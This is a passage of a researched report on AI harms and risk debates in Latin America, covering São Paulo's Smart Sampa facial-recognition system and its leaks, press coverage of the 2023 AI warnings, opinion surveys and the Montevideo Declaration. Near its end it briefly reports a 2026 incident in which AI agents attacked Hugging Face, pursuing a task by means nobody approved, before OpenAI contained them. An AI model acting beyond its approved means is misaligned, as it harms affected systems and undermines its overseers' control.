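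His case also casts doubt on the official statistics. Both his visits to the 26th station fell within the period of the second report. That report lists nobody released there because of a record error or face mismatch, and only one person released because of an outdated warrant. At least one of his visits is therefore missing from the report, perhaps because the city counts only stops by its own guards.

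### Who checks the system

Veja's *Falhas no Smart Sampa expõem Sentinelx e contrato de R$ 588 milhões* reports that the city of São Paulo admitted it has no access to Smart Sampa's source code or AI models and does not commission independent audits of the algorithms. The city says the municipal audit court oversees the programme, and the contract provides for periodic audits and security tests, but none of this has led to a published error rate for the software. In October 2026 the Prefeitura de São Paulo still listed only two transparency reports on its website, although the period covered by the second had ended eleven months earlier.

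That month the news site UOL revealed a failure that the city had not made public. For about 11 months, 181 logins and passwords had sat in a public online repository. According to Meia Hora's *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (2026), they gave access to more than 58,000 cameras, including some in nurseries and mental-health centres. Sampi's *Falha de segurança no Smart Sampa será investigada* (2026) describes how UOL's reporters got in by using an AI tool to build a copy of the control interface, then recorded themselves waving at the cameras on a street in central São Paulo. Experts told Veja that outsiders might also have been able to insert false facial-recognition records.

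The mayor, Ricardo Nunes, blamed a municipal guard who had been collecting passwords. In iG's *Nunes defende Smart Sampa após vazamento e culpa agente da GCM* (2026), he calls the system "absolutely secure" and says the city had known about the leak, used it as bait and detected no improper access. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reporters' success. The National Human Rights Council, a federal body, pointed out that people shared predictable passwords, so the access records cannot show who was using the system. The lack of recorded misuse is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

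The council asked for Smart Sampa's suspension, and state prosecutors opened an investigation. In early November, Magalhães (2026), in *Nova falha no Smart Sampa expõe 17 mil câmeras*, reported a second flaw that left 17,000 cameras accessible without a password. The police began their own inquiry ten days later, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

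### The police's case

By March 2026, Smart Sampa had helped catch about 3,000 fugitives and nearly 4,000 people committing crimes. In the second reporting period, the guards caught 38 people wanted for murder and 28 wanted for rape. The system also located 63 missing people. A critic who mentions only the wrongful stops leaves out real benefits, including to poor people, who suffer much of Brazil's crime. One pensioner told AFP that she completely approved of the cameras, though they reminded her of Orwell's *1984*.

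However, the city listed the offences of almost half of the 3,000 fugitives as "other", and a report by lawyers and campaigners, cited by AFP, found that nearly all of those people owed child support. Brazilian law allows jail for this, and the money matters to the children, but the offence is very different from the violent crime used to justify the programme in public.

The evidence on crime rates is weak on both sides. The city cites a fall of nearly 15% in robberies in 2025. In Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, a researcher from O Panóptico says that street robbery and violent crime did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022 in Bahia, the state that had used the technology most. Both are before-and-after comparisons. Measuring the cameras' effect would require comparing similar districts with and without them over the same months.

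### Algorithmic racism

The Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva treats errors like these as part of a larger problem. His *Racismo algorítmico* (2022) covers facial recognition, photo filters and credit scoring, according to Brasil de Fato. Algorithmic racism is racial hierarchy reproduced through the design, data or use of automated systems. In policing, a developer may train software on too few Black faces, a court may supply a list shaped by decades of unequal arrests, and a commander may put the cameras where Black people live.

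These causes are easy to confuse when the only evidence is a count of arrests. A large Black share among the people arrested might come from the software's mistakes, but flawless software would also produce it if most of the fugitives on the watchlist were Black. The watchlist can affect errors too. False matches tend to link people of the same sex and similar age and colour, so a list full of young Black men puts innocent young Black men at greater risk even if the software compares every pair of photographs equally well. Studies in several countries have found higher error rates for Black people, and Nunes told the Chamber that 2025 research still found them. To find out whether this holds in São Paulo, an auditor would need to know how many people in each group were scanned and how many innocent people in each were flagged.

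Silva's concept of algorithmic racism does not depend on how accurate the cameras are. It would still apply to a system that never misidentified anyone if that system led to the imprisonment of thousands of Black men for minor drug offences. This makes the concept useful against vendors who promise that the next version will be fairer, but also harder to refute, since no accuracy test could count against it. A fair test would compare how often the police and courts pursue Black and white people for the same conduct.

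Activists want a ban on facial recognition rather than better software. The campaign *Tire o meu rosto da sua mira* ("take my face out of your sights") documents abusive and opaque uses of the technology. Brasil de Fato (2023) reported in December on a letter from 50 organisations that blamed it for aggravating racist practices, in a country with the world's third-largest prison population. Araújo's *Genocídio, necropolítica e inteligência artificial* goes further and treats facial recognition as part of what he calls the genocide of Black Brazilians.

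The argument for a ban does not require any view on extinction, though other people can easily use these cases to criticise talk of future catastrophe. The explicit contrast with apocalyptic threats comes from writers such as Dora Kaufman. The 50 organisations signed a letter about police cameras, which does not show that they all share her view.

### What a police camera says about a frontier model

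Sousa's treatment has no bearing on whether a far more capable system could escape human control, because Smart Sampa compares photographs and nobody expects it to make plans of its own. Both problems may exist, but counting the people harmed by facial recognition does not show how likely a loss of control is.

A better argument is that a government with little money should deal with wrongful stops first, because they happen every month, while an AI catastrophe may never come. This is probably right for a Brazilian city, which can fix its own watchlist but can do very little about a laboratory in California. Applying it as a general rule would require an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

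The cameras provide evidence about human oversight, which many proposals for frontier models also rely on. São Paulo promises that a person will review every alert, yet in one year guards took 59 people to a station because of mistaken facial matches. The city bought software it cannot examine, and the public learned from journalists about a leak that lasted 11 months. The comparison is limited because a frontier laboratory has far more expertise than a municipal guard, but São Paulo's experience is, if anything, a reason to worry more about advanced AI.

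## How the region's press received the 2023 letter and statement

Foreign writers supplied many of the warnings that appeared in Latin American press coverage of the pause letter and the extinction statement, and many of the objections to those warnings. The letter and the statement were American stories, and an editor in the region could run a finished article from Reuters or translate one from El País. By contrast, Brazilian journalists uncovered the Smart Sampa password leak themselves.

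### What researchers counted

Researchers have measured how the press in Argentina, Peru and Brazil covered AI in general, rather than the letter and statement. Their counts still show what kind of news surrounded the warnings.

*Encuadres en la cobertura sobre IA en Argentina* (Azzara, 2023) examined 100 articles published between 22 February and 17 June 2023, 20 from each of five popular news sites. Twenty-three dealt only with how AI would shape humanity's future, and 16 of those were pessimistic. The 100 articles as a whole, though, were mostly optimistic about the future. More than half reported on AI at work or in industry, or on more efficient tools, and many explained how to get a new application or copy a viral image.

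Articles about regulation mostly concerned the European Union, and their tone was more often negative than positive. Some writers criticised Europe's approach to regulating AI, and others associated any regulation with a loss of freedom. The pause letter's request for restraint was therefore likely to meet opposition from economic liberals as well as from critics of Silicon Valley. Azzara took the articles from each site's list of "most relevant" items in one week of June, so the sample favours articles that the sites' software ranked highly.

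For Peru, Yucra-Mamani, Aragón-Cruz and Torres-Cruz (2024), in *La inteligencia artificial en el entorno mediático*, classified 302 articles from the first half of 2023 by their attitude to AI. Only 103 came from Peruvian outlets. The rest came from the Spanish-language services of CNN and Euronews and from Spain's El País. Adding up the figures by outlet gives this comparison:

| Outlets | Articles | Favourable | Critical | Neutral |
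|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Comercio | 27 | 21 | 1 | 5 |
| La República | 55 | 26 | 24 | 5 |
| Three other Peruvian outlets | 21 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| CNN, Euronews and El País | 199 | 95 | 66 | 38 |

In the Peruvian outlets, 63% of articles were favourable to AI, compared with 48% in the foreign ones. Nearly all the Peruvian criticism appeared in one newspaper, La República. The researchers report a reliability score of 0.40, which they call moderate, though 0.7 is a more usual minimum. The gap between El Comercio and La República is probably too large to result from classification errors, but such errors could explain the smaller differences.

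The "critical" category also mixes different complaints. The researchers' examples include a headline about Stephen Hawking predicting the end of the human race and another about a robot that had become racist and sexist. A count of critical articles therefore cannot show whether the press covered extinction at the expense of discrimination.

The Brazilian evidence is slightly more useful on that point, although it dates from January 2024. *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Essenfelder and Ranieri, 2026) analysed 104 articles from the print editions of Folha de S.Paulo and O Globo. About a quarter were positive, slightly fewer were negative and the rest were neutral. Articles on the economy mostly presented AI as an opportunity. None of the articles on politics was positive, and 13 were negative, with references to disinformation, manipulation and loss of control. Folha's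 opinion writers were much more critical than its reporters.

Essenfelder and Ranieri thought the newspapers gave too little space to inequality, racism and misogyny in algorithms. Product launches were among the most frequent subjects, along with regulation and technology in general. If other coverage displaced algorithmic racism that month, it was more likely coverage of new phones and software than of human extinction. Reporters quoted other media most often, followed by people from companies and market analysts. They quoted academics, politicians and civil society less often.

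None of these studies measured what readers believed. Someone in Lima who saw the Hawking headline may have worried about it or dismissed it.

### Imported warnings and imported objections

The individual articles discussed below came from a handful of leads and four web searches, not a systematic search of each country's newspapers. They include nothing from Colombia between March and July 2023. The articles are not a representative sample, so they illustrate which arguments were available but not how common each one was.

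The Peruvian broadcaster Latina carried Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* on its website. In Mexico, Plaza de Armas published an unsigned report on the extinction statement. In southern Brazil, the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (IHU), based at a Jesuit university, published El País (2023) in Portuguese on its website.

A fourth article, in the Argentine business daily El Cronista, is of uncertain origin. It reads like a translation of an American magazine piece, but the only credit is to issue 354 of the business magazine Apertura.

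| Article | People quoted | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in Peru | Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor in New York | Propaganda, cybercrime, non-human minds that replace people |
| Plaza de Armas, in Mexico | Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction, disinformation, job losses, machines cleverer than people |
| El País, in Brazil | Sam Altman and Hinton | Extinction, disinformation, job losses, machines whose goals do not benefit people |
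| El Cronista, in Argentina | Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Joelle Pineau of Meta | Disinformation, a few companies making all the decisions |

None of the four reports quotes a Latin American. All of them, including those on extinction, mention a present harm, disinformation or propaganda, but none mentions bias, police surveillance or the people who label data.

Some of the coverage contained factual errors. Plaza de Armas dates the launch of ChatGPT to November 2023, about six months after its own article was published. The Portuguese version of El País calls the Center for AI Safety the "Center for AI Security", an easy mistake because Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* mean both safety and security. A reader could mistake an organisation concerned with uncontrollable machines for one that protects computer networks.

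The El Cronista article shows that scepticism about the pause letter also came from abroad. Its unnamed writer reports that critics faulted the Future of Life Institute for worrying about the wrong things, and notes that people in technology tend to overrate whatever is in fashion, as they did virtual reality and voice assistants. The writer adds that those who expect AI to end poverty and those who expect it to end civilisation both encourage the belief that Silicon Valley is building something more powerful than outsiders can understand. Williams and Miceli made much the same complaint, but the El Cronista article includes quotations from North America.

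IHU's website carried a wider range of views. It republished a report by Nakagawa (2023) on the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the pause letter understated the danger and wanted to shut everything down. It also published a piece by the Slovenian philosopher Žižek (2023), who expected AI to end capitalism as we know it, and an essay by the Italian philosopher Franco Berardi that quotes the letter at length (IHU, 2023). The reading list under the El País report includes foreigners such as Naomi Klein and Noam Chomsky and Brazilians such as the logician Walter Carnielli, who called AI a very useful tool but not intelligent.

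In Mexico, a research group at UNAM published Spanish summaries of foreign articles. These include *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times report on the extinction statement, and *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023), an opposing essay by Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic of the technology industry. Morozov argues that the danger lies in neoliberal politics rather than rebellious robots. His main example is Uber, which attracted passengers with investor-subsidised fares, then raised them when the investors wanted profits. He expects AI companies to sell cheap services to hospitals and schools in the same way, then raise prices once those institutions depend on them.

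In his August 2023 summary, the Mexican writer Oscar Sánchez added his own view that the potential existential risks deserved close attention, but that readers should not forget how much neoliberal capitalism was shaping the field. Unlike Morozov, he did not treat the two concerns as competing.

### Local writers

Local authors also disagreed about the warnings. In Chile, Mensaje's *Los riesgos de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) called the technology's potential undeniable and described significant risks "for our civilisation". Longer texts from Argentina and Brazil show how people reached such different views.

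Massare's article in *Le Monde diplomatique* has the most local reporting. It presents the Montevideo Declaration, a statement by Latin American AI researchers, as a reply to the pause letter, although the Declaration came first. Massare interviewed two signatories, Luciana Benotti and the University of Buenos Aires computer scientist Fernando Schapachnik. They worry most about the taking of data, job losses, cultural and racial bias, and errors that nobody can explain.

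Schapachnik argues, without relying on any forecast about superintelligence, that it no longer matters whether these systems are really intelligent. Employers only need a machine good enough to do a trained person's tasks, and such a machine could put people out of work overnight. He expects the effects to be especially severe in Latin America, because many jobs there are poor and retraining is difficult.

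Massare is less careful with the pause letter's argument. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as multipurpose systems that can produce new text and images, which roughly describes ChatGPT. The term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and many of the letter's signatories feared what might follow ChatGPT. Massare's definition largely removes loss of control from the discussion, leaving the dangers his interviewees already emphasised.

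Even so, Schapachnik wants regulation that many safety researchers would welcome. He compares AI to medicines and wants systems classified by risk and tested before release, under a combination of international rules and a local regulator. Benotti criticises OpenAI for releasing products and leaving society to find the faults. Schapachnik's example of a fault is unacceptable bias, and a frontier-safety researcher would also test whether a system could help someone with pathogens, but both want the company to establish that a product is safe before selling it.

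*Inteligencia artificial, una amenaza existencial para la humanidad*, an opinion article published in La Nación on 17 June 2023, takes the opposite view and calls AGI the greatest existential threat humanity faces. The writer says he wrote the Manifesto for Global Democracy, so he is probably the Argentine congressman Fernando Iglesias. He argues that the world has twenty-first-century technology, a twentieth-century economy and nineteenth-century politics.

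He sees danger whether or not people keep control of AGI. If they lose control, he expects them to depend on an entity that regards them as they regard ants. Even if they keep it, he expects knowledge of weapons of mass destruction to spread until somebody uses it, and his list of possible users includes the North Korean regime, Iran's ayatollahs, terrorist groups, global corporations and the two great powers. Because some 200 sovereign states put their own interests first, he concludes that only global democratic institutions could manage either danger.

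His argument is weakest on the first danger, where he asserts that AGI would have access to all human technologies, "including the atomic arsenal", without explaining how. He admits that nobody knows how to control AGI technically and fears it may already be too late, but his remedy, a world parliament, would take decades to build even if governments wanted one.

He used the Future of Life Institute's warnings to support an old cause, world federalism, much as Benotti extended an old complaint about grain exports to cover ChatGPT. For decades, he writes, members of the World Federalist Movement had wondered what could force humanity to act as one community, and their answer was a Martian invasion. In his account, AGI now plays that part. He never mentions Latin America, although he could have argued that Argentina would have more say in a world assembly than in an agreement between Washington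 and Beijing.

On 9 July 2023 Folha de S.Paulo printed an interview with Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist who calls AI a hoax, under a headline describing AI as marketing for exploiting human labour. Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, reproduced the interview with his own replies in *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023).

Nicolelis argues that intelligence belongs to living things that evolved by dealing with one another and a changing environment. He says a computer can beat the world chess champion because chess has fixed rules, but it could not survive a match night at the stadium of Palmeiras, a São Paulo football club. He calls Hinton's claims about superior machine intelligence absurd, and answers the point about speed by saying that a tortoise is extremely intelligent, just slow. He also thinks intuition and creativity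 are beyond computation, and asks what the formula for beauty is. That is a good question, but it does not show what a machine can do in practice.

His argument about labour is stronger. An employer can threaten to replace a worker with an application unless she accepts a tenth of her present wage. The threat can work even if the application would do the job badly, so AI may lower wages without replacing anyone.

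When the interviewer asked whether he agreed with the warnings about risks to the species, Nicolelis said the risks were "tremendous". He gave the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose makers told it to complete a mission but forgot to say that it must not kill the crew. He said that people who delegate a task cannot list all the restrictions that evolution has made obvious to them. This is close to a standard argument for loss of control, though the headline does not mention it. The argument is compatible with his scepticism because HAL does not have to be intelligent in his sense to be dangerous.

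Setzer agrees that machines need human supervision, and thinks someone should check any computer result that affects people before anyone acts on it. But he warns that doctors who rely on diagnostic software may lose the ability to make diagnoses themselves. If that happens, the supervisors will become less able to catch mistakes as the machines take on more of the work. His other objections to Nicolelis rest partly on a belief that the brain does not produce thought. Few neuroscientists would accept that, but his warning about doctors does not depend on it.

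### After 2023

It is not yet known whether local coverage changed once real events supported the warnings. The counts from Argentina, Peru and Brazil stop in January 2024 at the latest, before the superintelligence statement of October 2025 and the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Two essays from outside the 2023 sample add to the range of views, though they are too few to establish a trend. Revista de la Universidad de México published an essay that traces the thinking of AI circles to transhumanism, the hope of overcoming ageing and death through technology. Its reference to OpenAI's "perhaps former" chief executive suggests that it dates from around Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. From Colombia, Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta* takes Hinton and Bengio seriously, but raises the concern that humanity may lose its place as the dominant intelligence without physically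 disappearing.

A proper comparison would use the same newspapers for equal periods after the pause letter, the 2025 statement and the Hugging Face attack. Researchers would record whom each article quotes and whether it treats loss of control as a forecast or as something that has already begun. They would also have to separate wire stories from locally written articles, since otherwise a change of tone at Reuters could be mistaken for a change of view at a Peruvian newspaper that reprints its stories. Chile's research agency is funding a project that compares how newspapers in Chile and Spain present AI risk over time, which may provide part of the answer. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, a study of the Spanish press, acknowledges support from that project.

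The 2023 comparison with virtual reality and voice assistants in El Cronista is less convincing after the events of 2026. Nicolelis's HAL example is now more apt, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a task by means that nobody had approved. The Martian invasion in La Nación still looks far-fetched, since OpenAI was able to contain its agents.

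## What surveys say about fear of AI in Latin America

Surveys of Latin Americans measure general unease about AI fairly well, but their data on worry about particular harms is patchy. A respondent who says AI worries her may be thinking of a cloned voice asking her mother for money, of losing her job, or of the end of humanity, and headlines tend to report all of these as one fear. The large international surveys include no questions about extinction, so they cannot show whether the public agrees with critics who put present harms first.

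### Concern and excitement

The best recent figures come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center in Washington. Pew interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in the first four months of 2025. Its samples outside the United States are nationally representative and average almost 1,200 adults per country. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

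| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 30% |
| Argentina | 39% | 41% | 13% | 28% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 27% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 10% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 14% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% | 14% |

Brazilians answered almost exactly as Americans did, and Argentines much like the British. Answers varied more by age than by nationality. In Brazil, 60% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35.

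The last column shows a much bigger gap between the region and the North, and it makes the other columns harder to interpret. Only about 5% of Brazilians gave no answer about concern and excitement, so roughly a quarter of the sample must have given an opinion despite having heard nothing about AI. They may have been reacting to the interviewer's words, or to new technology in general.

Pew also asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively.

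| Share with some or a lot of trust in | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Sixty percent of Mexicans distrust the United States to regulate AI, so Mexican critics of rules written in Washington share a common view. Public opinion gives less support to advocates of technological sovereignty, because only a third of Argentines trust their own country to regulate AI, about as many as trust the United States. These answers partly reflect opinions of the current government, since supporters of the governing party tend to be more trusting. They may also reflect a lack of information, as about a third of Argentines were unsure whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI.

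### Help or harm

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covers far more of the region, but its interviews predate ChatGPT. The polling company Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries for the foundation, a British safety charity. Gallup described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

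| | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% |
| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% |
| Northern and western Europe | 48% | 27% |

About a third of Latin Americans had no opinion or did not know. The foundation suggests that countries that adopt a technology late are less enthusiastic because they only buy it, while the countries that develop it get the economic growth. This resembles Prebisch's account of core and peripheral economies. But it does not explain the United States, where 32% of respondents expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm, almost the same as in Latin America.

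The foundation points to religion to explain the American result. Worldwide, 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives thought AI would mostly help, compared with 48% of other people. The gap remained among people with internet access and higher education. Some Latin American unease about AI may therefore come from discomfort with the idea of a machine that thinks, and have little to do with foreign companies or extinction.

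An earlier result gave the region a reputation for fear of AI. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) covered an Oxford analysis of the 2019 poll, which found more concern in Latin America and the Caribbean than anywhere else. In that analysis, 49% of the region's respondents expected mostly harm, 15 points more than in 2021. The worldwide share hardly moved over the same period, from 30% to 28%, and it is hard to think of anything that would have reassured Latin Americans in particular. Differences in how the two analyses grouped countries or treated people without an opinion, and the pandemic's disruption of the interviews, are more likely explanations for the gap than a real change in opinion. In 2021 the most fearful region was eastern Africa, where 51% expected mostly harm.

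Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a newer wave, for which Gallup interviewed 143,459 people in 140 countries in 2025. The document lists AI among the subjects added in earlier waves and describes new questions on climate change and disaster warnings. It does not say whether the 2025 questionnaire repeated the question about AI.

### Particular harms

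Fraud worries many Latin Americans, although the best figure is not specifically about AI. In the 2021 poll, 56% of internet users in Latin America and the Caribbean were very worried that someone would steal their personal information online, compared with about 40% worldwide. Fraud includes crimes that don't need AI, such as stealing passwords, as well as crimes that do, such as cloning voices.

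The AI Monitor, an annual online survey by the polling company Ipsos, asks more directly about AI products. The 2024 edition had about 500 or 1,000 respondents in each of six Latin American countries. Gomez Pineda (2025), in *Tendencias en el desarrollo tecnológico, la percepción social y las iniciativas legales*, a report for the United Nations telecommunications agency, takes its figures from Stanford University's summary. (Ipsos has since repeated the survey, so these are not its latest numbers.)

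In Argentina, Brazil and Colombia, no more than half of respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Gomez Pineda sees no great concern about discrimination by AI in any of the Latin American countries surveyed. In Mexico, 76% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias.

The 2021 World Risk Poll gives some reason to think that national averages hide differences within countries. In Mexico, Peru, Ecuador and Nicaragua, people who had experienced discrimination because of their race, skin colour or sex were at least ten percentage points more likely than others to expect mostly harm from AI. Brazil is not among the 16 countries worldwide with a gap that large, despite its long debate about algorithmic racism. These comparisons rest on small groups. If 200 people in a sample of 1,000 report discrimination, the gap between them and everyone else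 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

The AI Monitor also includes a question for workers about how likely AI is to replace their jobs. The largest omission is surveillance. Neither Pew's questions nor the World Risk Poll's question about help and harm mentions police cameras, so they don't measure how many Brazilians worry about what happened to Ailton Alves de Sousa.

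### The people an online panel misses

The AI Monitor found more positive general attitudes toward AI than Pew did. It found more excitement than nervousness in Brazil and Colombia, and high levels of both in Mexico and Peru. Nervousness outweighed excitement only in Chile, which leads the region in AI. Majorities of Mexicans (70%) and Brazilians (56%) said AI products excited them.

Most of the difference from Pew comes from the questions. The AI Monitor asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person who feels both can agree with both, while Pew asks people to weigh one against the other. Adding Pew's "more excited" and "equally both" answers gives a figure roughly comparable to the AI Monitor's for excitement, 60% in Mexico and 47% in Brazil, which leaves a gap of about ten points in each country. Some of that gap may be due to the different survey years, and some to who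 answered.

Ipsos cautions that its online samples in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru are more urban, better educated or richer than the population, and represent the more "connected" part of it. Gomez Pineda omits this warning and presents the results as the views of each country's citizens. Google's survey *Our Life With AI* also recruits people online. For the 2025 edition, Ipsos (2026) questioned about 1,000 adults in each of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in September and October, using online panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the internet. Google sells AI, which is another reason to read its results with some care.

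The bias probably makes the region look calmer than it is. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that people with less education and people who use the internet less often are especially likely to be mainly concerned. The 2021 World Risk Poll allows a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that three-quarters of a country's adults have internet access and that adults with and without access answer as their counterparts did worldwide.

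| | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| People with internet access | 44% | 26% |
| People without it | 28% | 32% |
| Whole country | 40% | 28% |

An online survey in this country would overstate optimism by four points and understate pessimism by about two, which is too little to make a fearful country look enthusiastic. The real error could be larger, because people who join survey panels also differ from other internet users. Pollsters can adjust for age, but they would then be using the answers of a retired engineer in São Paulo to represent a farm worker of the same age in Piauí.

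Face-to-face surveys also have gaps. Gallup's local supervisors choose a starting point in advance and interviewers then try every third household, so people without internet access have a fair chance of being included. But Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that the samples may leave out places that are dangerous for interviewers, or that they can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. In Brazil, that could exclude much of the Amazon, including Yanomami villages.

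### What AI researchers were asked

Surveys of AI researchers do cover extinction. AI Impacts, a Californian research project, ran the best-known one, questioning 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

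The same researchers rated how much concern nearer dangers deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six per cent said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Many must have been worried about both inequality and extinction.

These results provide almost no evidence of what researchers in Latin America think. AI Impacts invited people who had published at one of six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and set no quotas by region. Few such papers come from Latin American institutions, and a Brazilian employed in Montreal could easily be counted as a Northern researcher. The published results give no separate figure for the region. If 1% of the respondents worked there, that would be 28 people, and a percentage based on them could be off by almost 20 points either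 way. Only about 15% of those contacted took part, so even the overall figures may not be typical of the field. A survey of participants at Khipu, a Latin American AI conference, at least samples the relevant group.

### Would the public rank the risks as the critics do?

These surveys don't distinguish fear of present harms from fear of a catastrophe. A Brazilian who is "more concerned than excited" could belong to one of the 50 organisations that want to ban police cameras, or could fear a catastrophe like the one in *The Terminator*. The 34% of Latin Americans who expected mostly harm were not asked to choose between the two, so critics of the existential-risk agenda have no better grounds for counting them as allies than the Center for AI Safety does.

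The evidence on particular harms doesn't settle the question either. Strong worry about stolen data would fit the critics' ranking only if people worried less about catastrophe, and nobody asked the same people about both. The low concern about discrimination in the AI Monitor suggests that the public's list of present harms may differ from the critics'.

American pollsters do ask about catastrophe, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses a risk to the future of humanity. A similar figure from Peru would not show people's priorities, because they can call extinction a serious risk but think it very unlikely and want the government to deal with scams first. The Americans in the Zurich experiments rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but likelihood is only part of how people rank risks.

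A useful survey would ask the same people how likely and how bad they think a wrongful arrest, a scam, a lost job and a loss of control over AI would be, and which their government should tackle first. It would need to interview people face to face, vary the order of the risks, and make it easy to say "I have never thought about it". The wording would also need testing, especially the ambiguous word *seguridad*. Before the 2025 World Risk Poll, Gallup tested whether 90 people in eight countries, including Brazil and Mexico, understood new questions as intended.

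## The Montevideo Declaration and the researchers behind it

On 10 March 2023, at the end of a machine-learning conference, a group of AI researchers in Latin America presented the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America. This was seven months before AI Impacts ran its survey.

### A question about diversity

Khipu is a Latin American machine learning conference inspired by Africa's Deep Learning Indaba. The 2023 edition ran from 6 to 10 March at the Universidad de la República in Montevideo and drew more than 300 people, according to Inria Chile, the Chilean centre of a French computing institute. Nanton (2023), in *My experience at the Khipu 2023 conference*, recalls that those present were mostly Latin American academics, with speakers from companies' research departments.

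Khipu was planned as an educational event. When the engineering faculty asked the government to declare it an event of national interest, Presidencia de la República (2023) recorded its aims as offering tutorials and talks and building a regional research community.

The Declaration grew out of a short survey. According to Khipu's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, the organisers asked participants a few days beforehand, "Why is Latin American cultural diversity important for AI?" People from 44 cities and 13 Latin American countries replied. Most wrote that the region is culturally very diverse, that it generates data for AI but has too small a part in developing it, and that AI cannot be fair without diversity.

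The organisers point out that over 90% of Latin Americans live in those 13 countries, but a group of machine-learning specialists is not necessarily typical of the people who live there. In their question, the organisers also took it for granted that diversity mattered. If they had asked what participants feared most about AI, the text might have been quite different. It would be rash to assume the authors considered human extinction and dismissed it.

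### What they signed

The Declaration is about a page long. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights organisation, reported on it within days, and IHU published the report in Portuguese with the full text. The signatories begin with the general principles that AI should serve people, respect human rights and cultural differences, and avoid reinforcing stereotypes or deepening inequality.

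The paragraph on risk is more demanding. The signatories say designers should assess and reduce risks as part of their work, and they call for ways to prevent, detect early "and even suspend" the deployment of technologies whose risks are unacceptable. They do not say who would order a suspension or what makes a risk unacceptable, but they propose criteria for classifying technologies by risk, so that governments can protect the public without blocking useful technologies.

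The researchers want higher productivity to lead to better working conditions and better jobs, with priority given to reducing unemployment and insecure employment. They don't propose a mechanism for this. Massare's article in *Le Monde diplomatique* mentions two that people were debating at the time: limits on how many jobs a company may automate, and a duty to retrain workers replaced by machines.

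The signatories also want Latin Americans to take part in research and development, not just produce raw data or "manual annotations of low added value". This is a reasonable ambition for computer scientists, but it offers less to the people who do the annotation, since the declaration includes no specific demand about their pay or their right to appeal when a platform cuts off their work. Venezuela, which supplied many of these workers, is not among the 13 countries in the survey.

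The only way they mention to achieve sovereignty over AI strategy and regulation is to train people to the highest level and develop critical thinking, and they give Khipu as the example. This costs far less than a national language model, but trained people can leave. Guillermo Sapiro and Alejandro Ribeiro, two Uruguayans on the 2023 programme, both worked at American universities.

In the declaration's last paragraph, the signatories ask developers to be honest about what their systems cannot do, "without exaggerating their capabilities". The obvious target is advertising, though a sceptic could equally use the phrase against predictions of superintelligence. The signatories don't mention superintelligence, extinction or facial recognition. Vía Libre added the example of facial recognition in its own report.

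### Before the pause letter

The order of events in 2023 is clear:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Researchers present the Declaration at Khipu's closing ceremony |
| 14 March | Vía Libre reports on it; OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 17 March | IHU publishes the report and the text in Portuguese |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | News of the pause letter spreads around the world |
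| May | Massare calls the Declaration a response to it |

The ministers who later borrowed from the Montevideo Declaration also date it to 10 March, in a footnote to their *Declaración de Santiago*. The Montevideo authors therefore finished writing before GPT-4's public release.

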